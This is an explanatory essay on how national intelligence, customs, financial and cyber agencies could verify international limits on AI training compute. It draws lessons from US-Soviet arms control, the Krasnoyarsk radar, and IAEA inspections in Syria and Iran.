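# Using National Intelligence and Cybersecurity Agencies to Verify and Enforce International AI Agreements

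## What an AI agreement would need to check, and which agencies could check it

International AI agreements are proposed treaties in which states would accept limits on how they and the companies on their territory build or use advanced artificial intelligence. Supporters want to reduce dangers that cross borders, such as AI systems that help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction or that escape human control. But a state that holds back while a rival secretly continues may end up weaker and no safer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, therefore argues that states might cooperate only if they can check on one another.

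National intelligence and cybersecurity agencies could do part of that checking. They photograph foreign territory from space, intercept communications, recruit informants and watch for intrusions into computer networks. American and Soviet services used some of these methods to check compliance with nuclear arms treaties.

No agreement that both limits AI development and provides for verification appears to be in force as of December 2026. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which had 21 signatories in June (Council of Europe, 2026), concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit what anyone may build. It also needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Kaderverdrag van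 de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, recorded only the European Union's ratification in its updates up to 29 June. The United States and China held talks on AI during 2026, but in late November *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still described practical arrangements between the two as needing further research and testing.

### Why computation is the usual thing to limit

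Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on an enormous body of data. Training runs on AI chips, specialized processors that perform many calculations at once. Developers put thousands of these chips in data centers, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. The usual unit of computation, or "compute", is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single basic arithmetic operation. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or a whole data center.

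The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the maximum speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the duration in seconds. The Nvidia H100, which many papers on the subject use as a standard unit, performs at most about $10^{15}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of that speed would perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in about 29 days, while one thousand would need more than nine months.

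The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why compute is easier to check than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, whereas chips are physical objects that a state can count and withhold. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. The chips are then sold and shipped across borders. Once installed, they need electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), citing Nvidia's data, gives a figure of about 10 megawatts around the clock for 10,000 H100 chips. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which cooling equipment must remove. Small devices can't be checked this way. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found workable approaches for data centers but severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

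A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which an agreement's rules apply. It can apply to the total used in one training run or to the speed of a facility, and some proposals use both because a small cluster can reach the same total as a large one by running longer. Domestic law already contains examples. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and a US executive order, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). Both relied on the companies' own figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither jurisdiction established an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure was accurate or that a developer had reported every run.

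The four international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training outright at different thresholds, ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP in total. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the lowest threshold in a month, while 100,000 of them would need more than nine months to reach the highest. An agency would therefore be looking for an unremarkable commercial building if the lowest threshold applied, and for a large industrial site if the highest did.

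Compute is also only a rough measure of danger. The 2026 *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, calls compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms let developers get the same result from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to catch. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get a powerful model while staying under the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and giving a finished model more computing time for each answer. It also found that no existing threshold regime imposes any duty on inference, the running of a model after training.

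### Three obligations and what breaking each would look like

The mildest obligation is to declare large training runs. In a scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. A state could violate this obligation by failing to declare a run or by understating its size. Because the training itself may be legal, a satellite photograph of a busy data center is weak evidence of a violation. Checking compliance requires comparing how the chips were used with what was declared.

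Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted a treaty, centered on the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above a compute threshold. The simplest violation would be a large run at a secret site. A subtler one would be a run in a known data center whose operator claims that the chips are only answering customers' questions. That claim is hard to disprove because most chips that run a finished model can also train a new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a remedy called compute accounting. The data center keeps a record of what its chips did, and a verifier tests the record, for instance by repeating some of the work on machines that both sides trust. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

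Verifiers would have little margin for error in accounting for chip use. At 40% of full speed, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A data center with 10,000 H100s has about 7.3 million chip-hours in a month, so leaving a tenth of one month's work unaccounted for would be enough to hide the run. A cheater could also divert smaller amounts over several months, or spread the run across sites that look too small to matter.

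The third obligation requires states to keep all large clusters under monitoring, so an unmonitored cluster breaks the agreement even if its chips sit idle or are used to forecast the weather. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into keeping monitored chips from prohibited uses, ensuring that all new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. The last two tasks suit intelligence agencies well, since an outsider can sometimes establish that a building, a shipment or a power line exists. It is much harder to learn from outside what the chips are computing, and Baker and colleagues write of "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used".

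### The agencies and what they collect

In *What is Intelligence?*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sorts intelligence by source. The table's rows for imagery, signals and human intelligence come from that list. The other rows cover bodies that most governments keep separate from their spy services.

| Kind | What it collects or does | US example | Example elsewhere | Possible sign of a violation |
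|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery intelligence | Photographs, radar and infrared pictures, often from satellites | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation | A new building with far more cooling than its neighbors |
| Signals intelligence | Intercepted communications and other electronic emissions | National Security Agency (NSA) | GCHQ (United Kingdom) | Engineers discussing an undeclared training run |
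| Human intelligence | Information from people, including recruited agents and defectors | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Ministry of State Security (China) | A technician's account of a site missing from the declarations |
| Financial intelligence | Reports of unusual payments, mostly from banks | Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) | AUSTRAC (Australia) | A shell company paying for thousands of chips |
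| Customs intelligence | Import and export records, cargo inspections | Customs and Border Protection | General Administration of Customs (China) | More servers entering a region than its declared sites can hold |
| National cyber defense | Protection of networks, investigation of break-ins | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | National Cyber Security Centre (United Kingdom) | Tampering with a monitoring device, or theft of model weights |

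These divisions are less neat in practice. The NSA and GCHQ also gather cyber intelligence (information gained by entering or observing computer systems), and each does defensive work too. Most human intelligence comes from overt collectors such as military attachés and debriefers, rather than spies, according to ODNI. ODNI also lists measurement and signature intelligence, the analysis of physical traces that identify an object or event. For a data center, those traces might be heat or vibration. Open-source intelligence uses public material, including building permits and company reports.

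Customs and financial bodies work mainly from their own country's records, so they mostly see goods and money that pass through that country. A state that makes or ships chips can see parts of the trade that other states can't.

### From a suspicion to a response

Edward Ifft, who has written on how international bodies judge compliance with arms treaties, distinguishes monitoring from verification, though people often use the words interchangeably. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, monitoring means gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification is a judgment, "made at the political level", on whether a party is keeping that obligation. Enforcement covers what other states do to deter, stop or punish a violation.

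Suppose two rival states have agreed to keep every cluster above 10,000 H100s under monitoring. The first state's customs service learns that a trading company in the second has bought far more servers than the declared sites can hold. Its financial intelligence unit traces the payments to an industrial park, where satellite images show a row of cooling towers beside a modest building. This monitoring doesn't yet prove a violation, because the building might be a cryptocurrency mine, which also uses a lot of power at a steady rate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 such mines in the United States, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts.

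Verification begins when the first government weighs the evidence. It might ask for an explanation through a joint commission, the channel that Washington and Moscow used for most of their arms treaties. Inspectors can also visit if the agreement allows it. Ifft explains that arms control inspection teams are allowed to identify an "ambiguity" but never a "violation", partly because that judgment may need evidence from sources they have not seen. He also argues that an international body may know enough to find a state in non-compliance but should hesitate to certify compliance, since the crucial site may be one that nobody inspected.

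If the government concludes that the park holds a hidden data center, it must choose a response, which could be a private protest, public exposure, sanctions or something harsher. In nuclear non-proliferation, a separate institution makes that choice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance and reports apparent breaches to the UN Security Council, which decides how to respond. Baker and colleagues cite this division as a parallel for their own separation of verification from enforcement. Referral doesn't guarantee a response, however. The IAEA's board reported North Korea's non-compliance to the Council in 2003, and Ifft noted about two years later that the Council had taken no action. Disputes that are never referred can also stall. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, found that success in resolving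 compliance concerns often depended on politics rather than technical questions.

### Methods with and without the suspect's consent

How much a state can learn also depends on how much the suspected state cooperates. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential paper, sorts ten methods by how much cooperation each requires. It presents the list as a first step and does not claim that the search for methods was systematic.

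| Group | Methods | Ways to evade them |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means, which a state can use alone | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Underground sites, strict secrecy, a data center inside a power plant, home-made chips, shell companies |
| Access-dependent methods | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers | Hidden hardware, doctored logs, work in an unregistered organization |
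| Hardware-dependent methods | Chips that report their location, chips that report forbidden uses | Altered chips or firmware, false locations |

The first group, national technical means, takes its name from nuclear arms control. In that field, the term refers to methods derived from intelligence activities, such as satellite imagery and sensors for radioactive particles (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly, for anything a state can do without the suspect's approval, so they include whistleblowers and financial data.

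Some of the five methods fit even that wider definition poorly. A determined government can stop its engineers from contacting foreigners, and the remedy that Wasil and colleagues suggest, regular interviews with staff, requires the access that these methods are supposed to do without. A state can monitor a rival's energy use by stealing grid data or placing meters on the grid, but Koopmanschap and Barten classify power monitoring as requiring the utility's cooperation. Only remote sensing is clearly available to one state acting alone against an unwilling rival, and satellites can observe only the outside of a building. Wasil and colleagues accept that national technical means are weak against concealment and against software violations.

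Inspections and special chips would fill much of that gap. However, inspections require consent, and special chips require both an agreement with the countries that make them and a way to handle the millions of ordinary chips already in use. Baker and colleagues expect methods that rely on people, including national intelligence, to be available sooner than methods that depend on new hardware. But they rate the effectiveness of intelligence as unclear and warn that its results would be harder for third parties to verify.

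Signals intelligence is not among the ten methods, and espionage comes up only as a way to obtain grid data. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellites and only two include cyber or signals intelligence. Secrecy probably explains some of this, since researchers using public sources can estimate what a commercial satellite would show but have little basis for judging what the NSA or its Chinese counterparts could intercept.

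## US-Soviet arms control: how satellite spying became a treaty right

The term "national technical means" came from official secrecy. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I. The Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting work on additional fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the land-based missiles with which each could strike the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited defenses against such missiles. Neither agreement provided for inspectors, whose access to Soviet territory had divided the two governments in the test-ban talks that ended in 1963. Each side would instead check the other by "national technical means of verification", which the agreements did not define.

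In practice the phrase mainly meant photographic satellites, supported by radars and listening posts. The US government did not officially admit to having such satellites until 1 October 1978, when President Jimmy Carter mentioned them in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center. According to documents collected by the National Security Archive (2007), a research group in Washington, officials wanted to persuade the public that the United States could monitor Soviet compliance. The Nixon administration had considered the same admission in 1972. The 1978 disclosure was still narrow. Three days before the speech, the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, told staff in *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) that the office itself was "still not officially admissible".

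### The three duties

Article XII of the ABM Treaty contains three duties, each of little use without the others. Under the first, each country must check on the other with its own "national technical means of verification", but only in ways that international law generally accepts. Satellites met that condition because they orbited above national airspace. A spy plane over Siberia or an agent inside a missile factory would not have met it. The article therefore protected observation from outside a country's territory but not espionage within it.

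Each country also promises not to interfere with the other's technical means when these operate lawfully. Shooting down a reconnaissance satellite or blinding its camera with a laser would break this promise.

The remaining duty is not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", because a country could otherwise make the satellite useless by hiding things from it. Neither side has to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that had always assembled submarines under a roof could go on doing so. The Interim Agreement, whose text appears in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, has the same clauses.

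The words "deliberate" and "impede" were open to interpretation, and the two governments argued over them in private at the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in Geneva at least twice a year. *Compliance With SALT I Agreements*, a State Department report of July 1979, describes these disputes and appears in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing that year.

In one case, American crews modernizing Minuteman missile silos from 1973 worked under prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve silos were covered at any time, for ten days to four weeks each. The Soviet Union called this deliberate concealment, and the United States replied that the shelters only kept out the weather. The Americans cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977, but the Soviets still objected, and in May 1979 the Americans stopped using them. In early 1977, the United States had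 also noticed a large net over a Soviet test silo. The Soviets denied that the Interim Agreement applied to the net, and then removed it. Both governments had changed what they were doing without conceding a breach, which was probably easier because the commission's proceedings were confidential.

Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the U.S. Senate that Soviet delegates to the commission insisted on a roughly equal number of complaints from each side. If Soviet activities were getting too much attention, they would find something for the Americans to defend.

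### How satellites counted silos

A missile silo is a deep concrete shaft with a heavy door. Digging one takes months and leaves spoil heaps, new roads and fences, usually at a known missile base. Satellites photographed these bases repeatedly, and analysts compared new pictures with older ones to find fresh excavations. They could also use the scale of a picture to measure a silo's opening, which mattered because the two sides had agreed not to enlarge their silos significantly. Once the door was closed, however, satellite photographs could not show whether there was a missile inside or how many warheads it carried.

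The negotiators dealt with this by limiting launchers instead of missiles. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), or SALT II, which the two presidents signed but which never entered into force, extended this approach to missiles carrying several warheads that could each strike a different target. It counted a launcher as holding such a missile if the launcher was of a type developed and tested for that purpose, whatever it actually held. Each side could therefore count launchers by their visible type without having to know what was under the nose cone.

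Detecting a silo did not always reveal its purpose. In 1973 the United States detected silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at several Soviet launch sites. If these were for missiles, they violated the Interim Agreement. The Soviet Union said they were hardened control posts for launch crews. American officials came to agree as more intelligence arrived, but they did not close the matter until early 1977.

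### Missile telemetry and the quarrel over encryption

Photographs show little about how a missile performs. For that, American agencies relied on telemetry, the stream of measurements that a missile under test sends by radio to its designers. Listening posts around the edge of the Soviet Union picked up the same signals. An instrument on board that measures acceleration gives, air resistance aside, the engine's thrust divided by the missile's mass:

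$$a = \frac{T}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{T}{a}.$$

An analyst who could estimate the thrust $T$ from other engine readings could therefore calculate the mass $m$ throughout the flight. The mass at the start is the launch-weight. The mass left after the main engines burn out is roughly the throw-weight, the useful load the missile can deliver. Small jolts late in the flight could show the missile releasing warheads one by one.

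These numbers became essential when SALT II set limits that depended on them. SALT I had banned converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones, but the two sides had not agreed on a definition of heavy. The United States announced its own definition, which the Soviet Union rejected before deploying the SS-19, a missile much larger than the United States had wanted to allow. The State Department acknowledged that this did not violate SALT I. SALT II defined heavy missiles by launch-weight and throw-weight, capped the number of warheads, and allowed each side one new type of light ICBM. A country that encrypted its telemetry could hide the information needed to check all of these limits.

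American negotiators sought a ban on such encoding in the autumn of 1978 and failed, according to *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, a press report from the time. In December, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance raised the issue with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. In *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Vance (1978) reported that Gromyko "did not contradict" the statement that the Soviet practice of 29 July would impede verification. During their meeting, the Soviet Union tested its heaviest missile, the SS-18, and encrypted the data, according to another press report, *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*. Sidney Graybeal, Buchheim's predecessor on the commission, later warned the U.S. Senate that "silence does not mean agreement," a general point that fits this episode well.

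The final text left each side free to encrypt except "whenever such denial impedes verification". This compromise had a flaw that was hard to fix, because proving that an encrypted signal had impeded verification would have required the Americans to reveal which signals they could normally receive and understand. Buchheim listed harm to sources and methods among the reasons for not raising an issue. The dispute continued into the 1980s. President Ronald Reagan included encryption among seven Soviet violations reported to Congress, and *Violating SALT*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank hostile to the Soviet position, put the encrypted share of test data from one new missile, the SS-X-25, at more than 90%. The 1991 START treaty replaced the compromise with a clearer rule that, with narrow exceptions, required both sides to broadcast their telemetry unencrypted and hand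 over recordings of it.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed each party to deploy new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A large radar deep inside a country, pointed across its own territory, could guide interceptors toward incoming warheads. Because such radars take years to build, a state preparing a forbidden nationwide defense would have to break the siting rule long before the defense was ready, and the other side would have time to react.

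An American satellite first detected a radar of this kind near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in July 1983. Construction had already been going on for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The building eventually stood 30 stories high, and American satellites watched the Soviet Union more closely than any other country, so the delay in finding it shows that a lack of sightings was weak evidence that nothing was there.

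The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and its antenna faced across some 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). These facts were plain once analysts had found the radar, so Moscow disputed its purpose. An agreed statement attached to the treaty exempted radars that tracked objects in outer space, and Soviet officials maintained that this was one of them. The press report *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* records that the Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and a definite one in February 1985.

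Soviet officials knew their explanation was false well before they gave it up. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, the arms control adviser Vitaly Katayev (1986) conceded that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced inward. In July 1988 the Soviet government offered to dismantle the station if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years (the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). Construction stopped that October, and the Soviets proposed turning the site into a space research center (the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did not promise to remove the radar unconditionally until September 1989. A month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". American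 officials saw the first evidence of dismantling in May 1990 (the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990), nearly seven years after the satellite had found the radar.

Gorbachev wanted a treaty that reduced strategic forces, and the United States had made removal of the radar a condition for concluding one. Better photographs can't explain the change, since Washington had known the radar's location and orientation for years. Shevardnadze implied that the Soviet military had misled civilian leaders, but Katayev's note shows that at least one official outside the armed forces understood the problem by 1986.

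An earlier, smaller case had followed the same pattern more quickly. In 1976 the Soviets missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers. The United States demanded that no more submarines with replacement missiles begin sea trials until the work was complete, and the Soviets agreed and complied. In both cases, the state caught in a violation corrected it when delay was holding up something it wanted.

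American analysts also identified the radar's location more reliably than the Soviets' reasons for building it. Many took the radar as a sign that Moscow was preparing a nationwide missile defense. According to an Arms Control Wonk (2019) essay, Shevardnadze told the Americans that it was an early-warning radar, built at that spot for convenience and to save money. If so, Washington had correctly identified a violation but misunderstood its purpose.

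### Declarations, inspectors and the end of New START

Later treaties included agreed data against which satellite observations could be checked. The need for such data had been clear since SALT I, when the American delegation gave the Soviets a list of both countries' ABM test ranges. The Soviets declined to confirm it, saying that national technical means would prevent any misunderstanding. In 1975 a new Soviet radar appeared on the Kamchatka Peninsula, which was not on the list, and the commission had to establish whether Kamchatka had been a test range all along. SALT II included agreed figures, such as 1,054 ICBM launchers for the United States and 1,398 for the Soviet Union.

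The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each side declared how many it had and where, inspectors checked the declarations and watched the missiles' destruction, and resident teams monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country. START added telemetry exchanges and inspections that counted the warheads on selected missiles. New START, in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It provided for regular data exchanges, up to 18 inspections a year, and a unique identification number for every missile.

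Declarations made the intelligence agencies' task easier. Agencies no longer had to find and count everything, because a single missile in a place where none should be was evidence of a breach. Inspectors and satellites could therefore check a sample of sites. Inspectors could also count the warheads on a missile, which no satellite could do.

Still, none of this guaranteed a remedy. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied the accusation and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. This time Russia apparently wanted the weapon more than anything the United States was offering for its removal.

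New START's cooperative measures ended before the treaty did. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In the treaty's last years, the United States again relied mainly on its own satellites and other intelligence.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no agreement has replaced it. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework. According to Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Donald Trump turned the offer down, and Washington called for a new arrangement that would include China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If there was one, it would have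 run out in August. That month, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were holding no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

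The satellites are still in orbit, but the expiry of New START ended the promise each side made in that treaty not to interfere with them or hide strategic weapons from them.

### What the clauses would mean for a data center

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues carry these clauses over into their draft AI treaty, but a data center is harder to verify than a missile silo. Both are large and stay in place. A silo exists to launch a missile, so counting silos was much of the work of judging compliance. A data center, however, may serve a bank, a weather service or an AI developer, and a satellite image of its roof doesn't show which. Nor can the image show the AI model inside, which is a file.

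One way around this is to monitor every large cluster regardless of what it computes, much as SALT II counted launchers by type regardless of what each one held. But this would subject a great deal of ordinary commercial computing to monitoring, while the SALT II rule burdened only the two countries' armed forces.

The Krasnoyarsk case supports basing rules on features that a satellite can see. Because the ABM Treaty regulated where a radar stood and which way it faced, Washington could show a breach without proving that the Soviets planned a nationwide defense. An AI agreement could similarly forbid any undeclared computing site above a certain power capacity. It would have to limit exemptions, because Moscow claimed for years that the radar was covered by the exemption for space tracking, and a cheater could use an exemption for scientific computing the same way. The parties would also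 have much less time to resolve a dispute. The Soviets never finished the Krasnoyarsk radar, so a seven-year dispute did limited harm. A forbidden training run might last only a month, and a commission that met twice a year might not discuss the site until the model was finished.

The non-interference clause would protect satellites that photograph data centers, as it protected those that photographed missile silos. It would probably not protect an agency that broke into a data center's network, because it covers only lawful means of verification, and the legality of cyber espionage is at best disputed. The data center's operator could expel the intruder and fix the vulnerability without violating the agreement. If the parties wanted a treaty right to gather intelligence by hacking, they would have to include it explicitly, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China agreeing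 to that.

An ordinary data center roof would fall under the concealment rule's exception for current construction practices. The most revealing equipment, such as chillers, cooling towers, transformers and backup generators, usually stands outside or on the roof. A new cover over this equipment would resemble the Minuteman shelters, and the operator could give an equally innocent reason for it, such as noise or snow. SALT II ended the shelter dispute by banning silo shelters that impeded verification, regardless of intent. An AI agreement could list the equipment that must remain visible from above. It would also have to record what counted as "current" practice at signing, because data center design changes quickly.

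Buried cooling is less clear-cut because an operator might have sound economic reasons to pipe waste heat underground to a river or a town's heating system. A ban would penalize good engineering. A better rule would require operators to declare where the heat goes and treat undeclared burial as concealment.

The old rules transfer worst to encrypted traffic. Telemetry came from a limited number of test flights and concerned only the missile, whereas data centers encrypt the traffic of enormous numbers of customers. Banning that encryption would expose those customers and make model weights easier to steal. It would also reveal little, since most of the traffic between chips during training never leaves the site. START's solution of handing over recordings looks more promising, and the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe closely resembles it. But the Americans could check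 the Soviet and later Russian tapes against the same broadcasts received by their own antennas, while an outsider has no comparable signal from inside a data center.

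## Intelligence given to international inspectors: Iraq, Syria and Iran

Washington and Moscow each had satellites that could check on the other. Most governments have no comparable satellites, and few would accept an accusation based on American or Russian photographs they had not seen. Agreements among many states therefore often rely on an international inspectorate, a body states create to check compliance on their behalf.

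James Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence agencies and inspectorates have complementary strengths. Agencies are more flexible and so more likely to find the first signs of secret activity, while inspectors have the legitimacy to enter a site and confirm or disprove the suspicion. To combine these strengths, agencies have to share some of their intelligence with inspectors. Acton considers this critical to effective verification but risky for both sides, because an agency may expose its sources and methods and an inspectorate may appear to be working for a national intelligence service.

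The IAEA long worked without intelligence from states. Hans Blix, who led the agency from 1981 to 1997, compared its early inspectors to accountants checking a bank's books. They verified states' declarations of nuclear material and had few powers to look elsewhere. In 1991, inspections after the Gulf War revealed a secret uranium enrichment program in Iraq that the IAEA had missed. Blix (2000) recounts in *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification* that the agency then began to seek satellite images, procurement data and intelligence. In 1992 it used satellite evidence for the first time, to support its suspicion that North Korea had undeclared nuclear material.

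### Syria: a tip that came after the bombs

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert near the Euphrates. Within seven weeks Syria had removed equipment, demolished what was left and buried it. In April 2008 the IAEA first received information that the building had been a nuclear reactor, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010). The United States published its evidence the same month, including photographs that appeared to show the reactor vessel under construction. It alleged that North Korea had helped build a reactor of the type it used to make plutonium for its own weapons.

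Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. It told them that the building had been a military installation connected with missiles, and that the area lacked the electricity and treated water a reactor would need. It then refused further access, saying that the IAEA had no authority over a non-nuclear military site. The IAEA replied that its agreement with Syria did not exempt military sites.

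The IAEA's 2011 report of the same title describes how the agency tested the allegation. Two member states supplied images taken just after the bombing, which seemed to show a central hall, heavy shielding and a pond for spent fuel. The IAEA bought a radar image from the same period and found it consistent with the states' images, within the limits of the radar image's resolution. It also used commercial satellite images from 2001 to 2007 to measure the building, which was similar in size to the North Korean reactor.

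Syria had more difficulty explaining the water pipes. It said the pumps on the river served a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometers to the east, but they were not connected to that plant before the bombing. One pipe carried river water to the building, and another ran from the building back to the river, downstream of the intake, as a reactor's cooling system would. After the bombing, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and laid a new one to the treatment plant.

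Soil samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria attributed to the Israeli missiles. The IAEA judged this improbable from the shape and distribution of the particles, but could not determine where they had come from. The IAEA also said it could not assess three other sites that the informants had linked to the reactor, because it had no access to them.

In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It noted that absolute proof is not available in such cases and that inspectors have to draw reasonable inferences from all the information they have. The agency's board found Syria in non-compliance, and the United Nations' *Letter dated 16 June 2011 from the Secretary-General* (2011) passed the finding to the Security Council, which took no action.

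Proof came only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In August 2026, the new authorities let inspectors visit Dair Alzour and led them to a second site. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reports that the IAEA found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, 55 tons of it in fuel rods. Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, described the reactor as nearly complete and capable of producing material for weapons (AFP's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026)).

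The original intelligence was therefore right about the reactor, and the inspectors had reached the same conclusion fifteen years earlier, even though most of the evidence was gone. They could have reached it sooner and with more confidence if the states that knew about the building had told them while it was still standing. In 2011 the IAEA formally regretted the delay in informing it and the use of force before it could establish the facts. Israel presumably feared that an inspection request would warn Syria, and the seven-week clean-up suggests that Syria would have acted on the warning.

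### Iran: secret plants and disputed documents

An exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's first big enrichment plant, at Natanz, in August 2002, and inspectors visited it the following February. Iran said that its agreement with the IAEA required it to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, which was correct at the time. But it also falsely claimed that it had never enriched uranium. Iran first refused to let inspectors take samples at a workshop in Tehran, then renovated the workshop before admitting them. Their swabs still picked up enriched uranium. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested enrichment centrifuges with uranium at the workshop.

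Iran blamed some of the highly enriched uranium particles on second-hand parts from abroad. The IAEA obtained comparable parts from Pakistan, where the design had come from, and tests on them largely supported Iran's account. Iran had lied about another matter, but by asking for an explanation of the particles and testing it, the IAEA found that Iran was mostly telling the truth about them.

A second plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, was revealed in September 2009. American, British and French services had followed its construction for years without telling the IAEA. Iran wrote to the agency about the plant on 21 September, probably because it had learned of the discovery, and four days later the three governments made their evidence public. Inspectors entered the plant within about a month. Iran described Fordow as a reserve site in case of attack and again cited the 180-day rule. The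 IAEA answered that Iran had agreed in 2003 to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them, and could not cancel that agreement on its own.

The documents on weapons work were much harder to judge than a building. In 2005 the United States showed the IAEA files, reportedly from an Iranian laptop, that described explosives tests and a redesigned missile nose cone that could hold a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries and complained that it could not properly answer documents it had not received. The states that supplied the documents had restricted what the IAEA could pass on. Iran's objection was fair, but the restrictions were there because a full copy might have shown Iran who had leaked it.

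The IAEA therefore sought corroboration from other sources. By November 2011 it had information from more than ten states, along with its own interviews and procurement records, and it judged this information "credible" overall because the technical content, names and dates were consistent. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and had continued some activities until 2009. Its board then closed the matter as part of a wider nuclear deal. The issue returned after Israeli agents stole a large archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Inspectors found uranium particles at undeclared sites, and Iran gave no explanation that the IAEA considered technically credible. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations.

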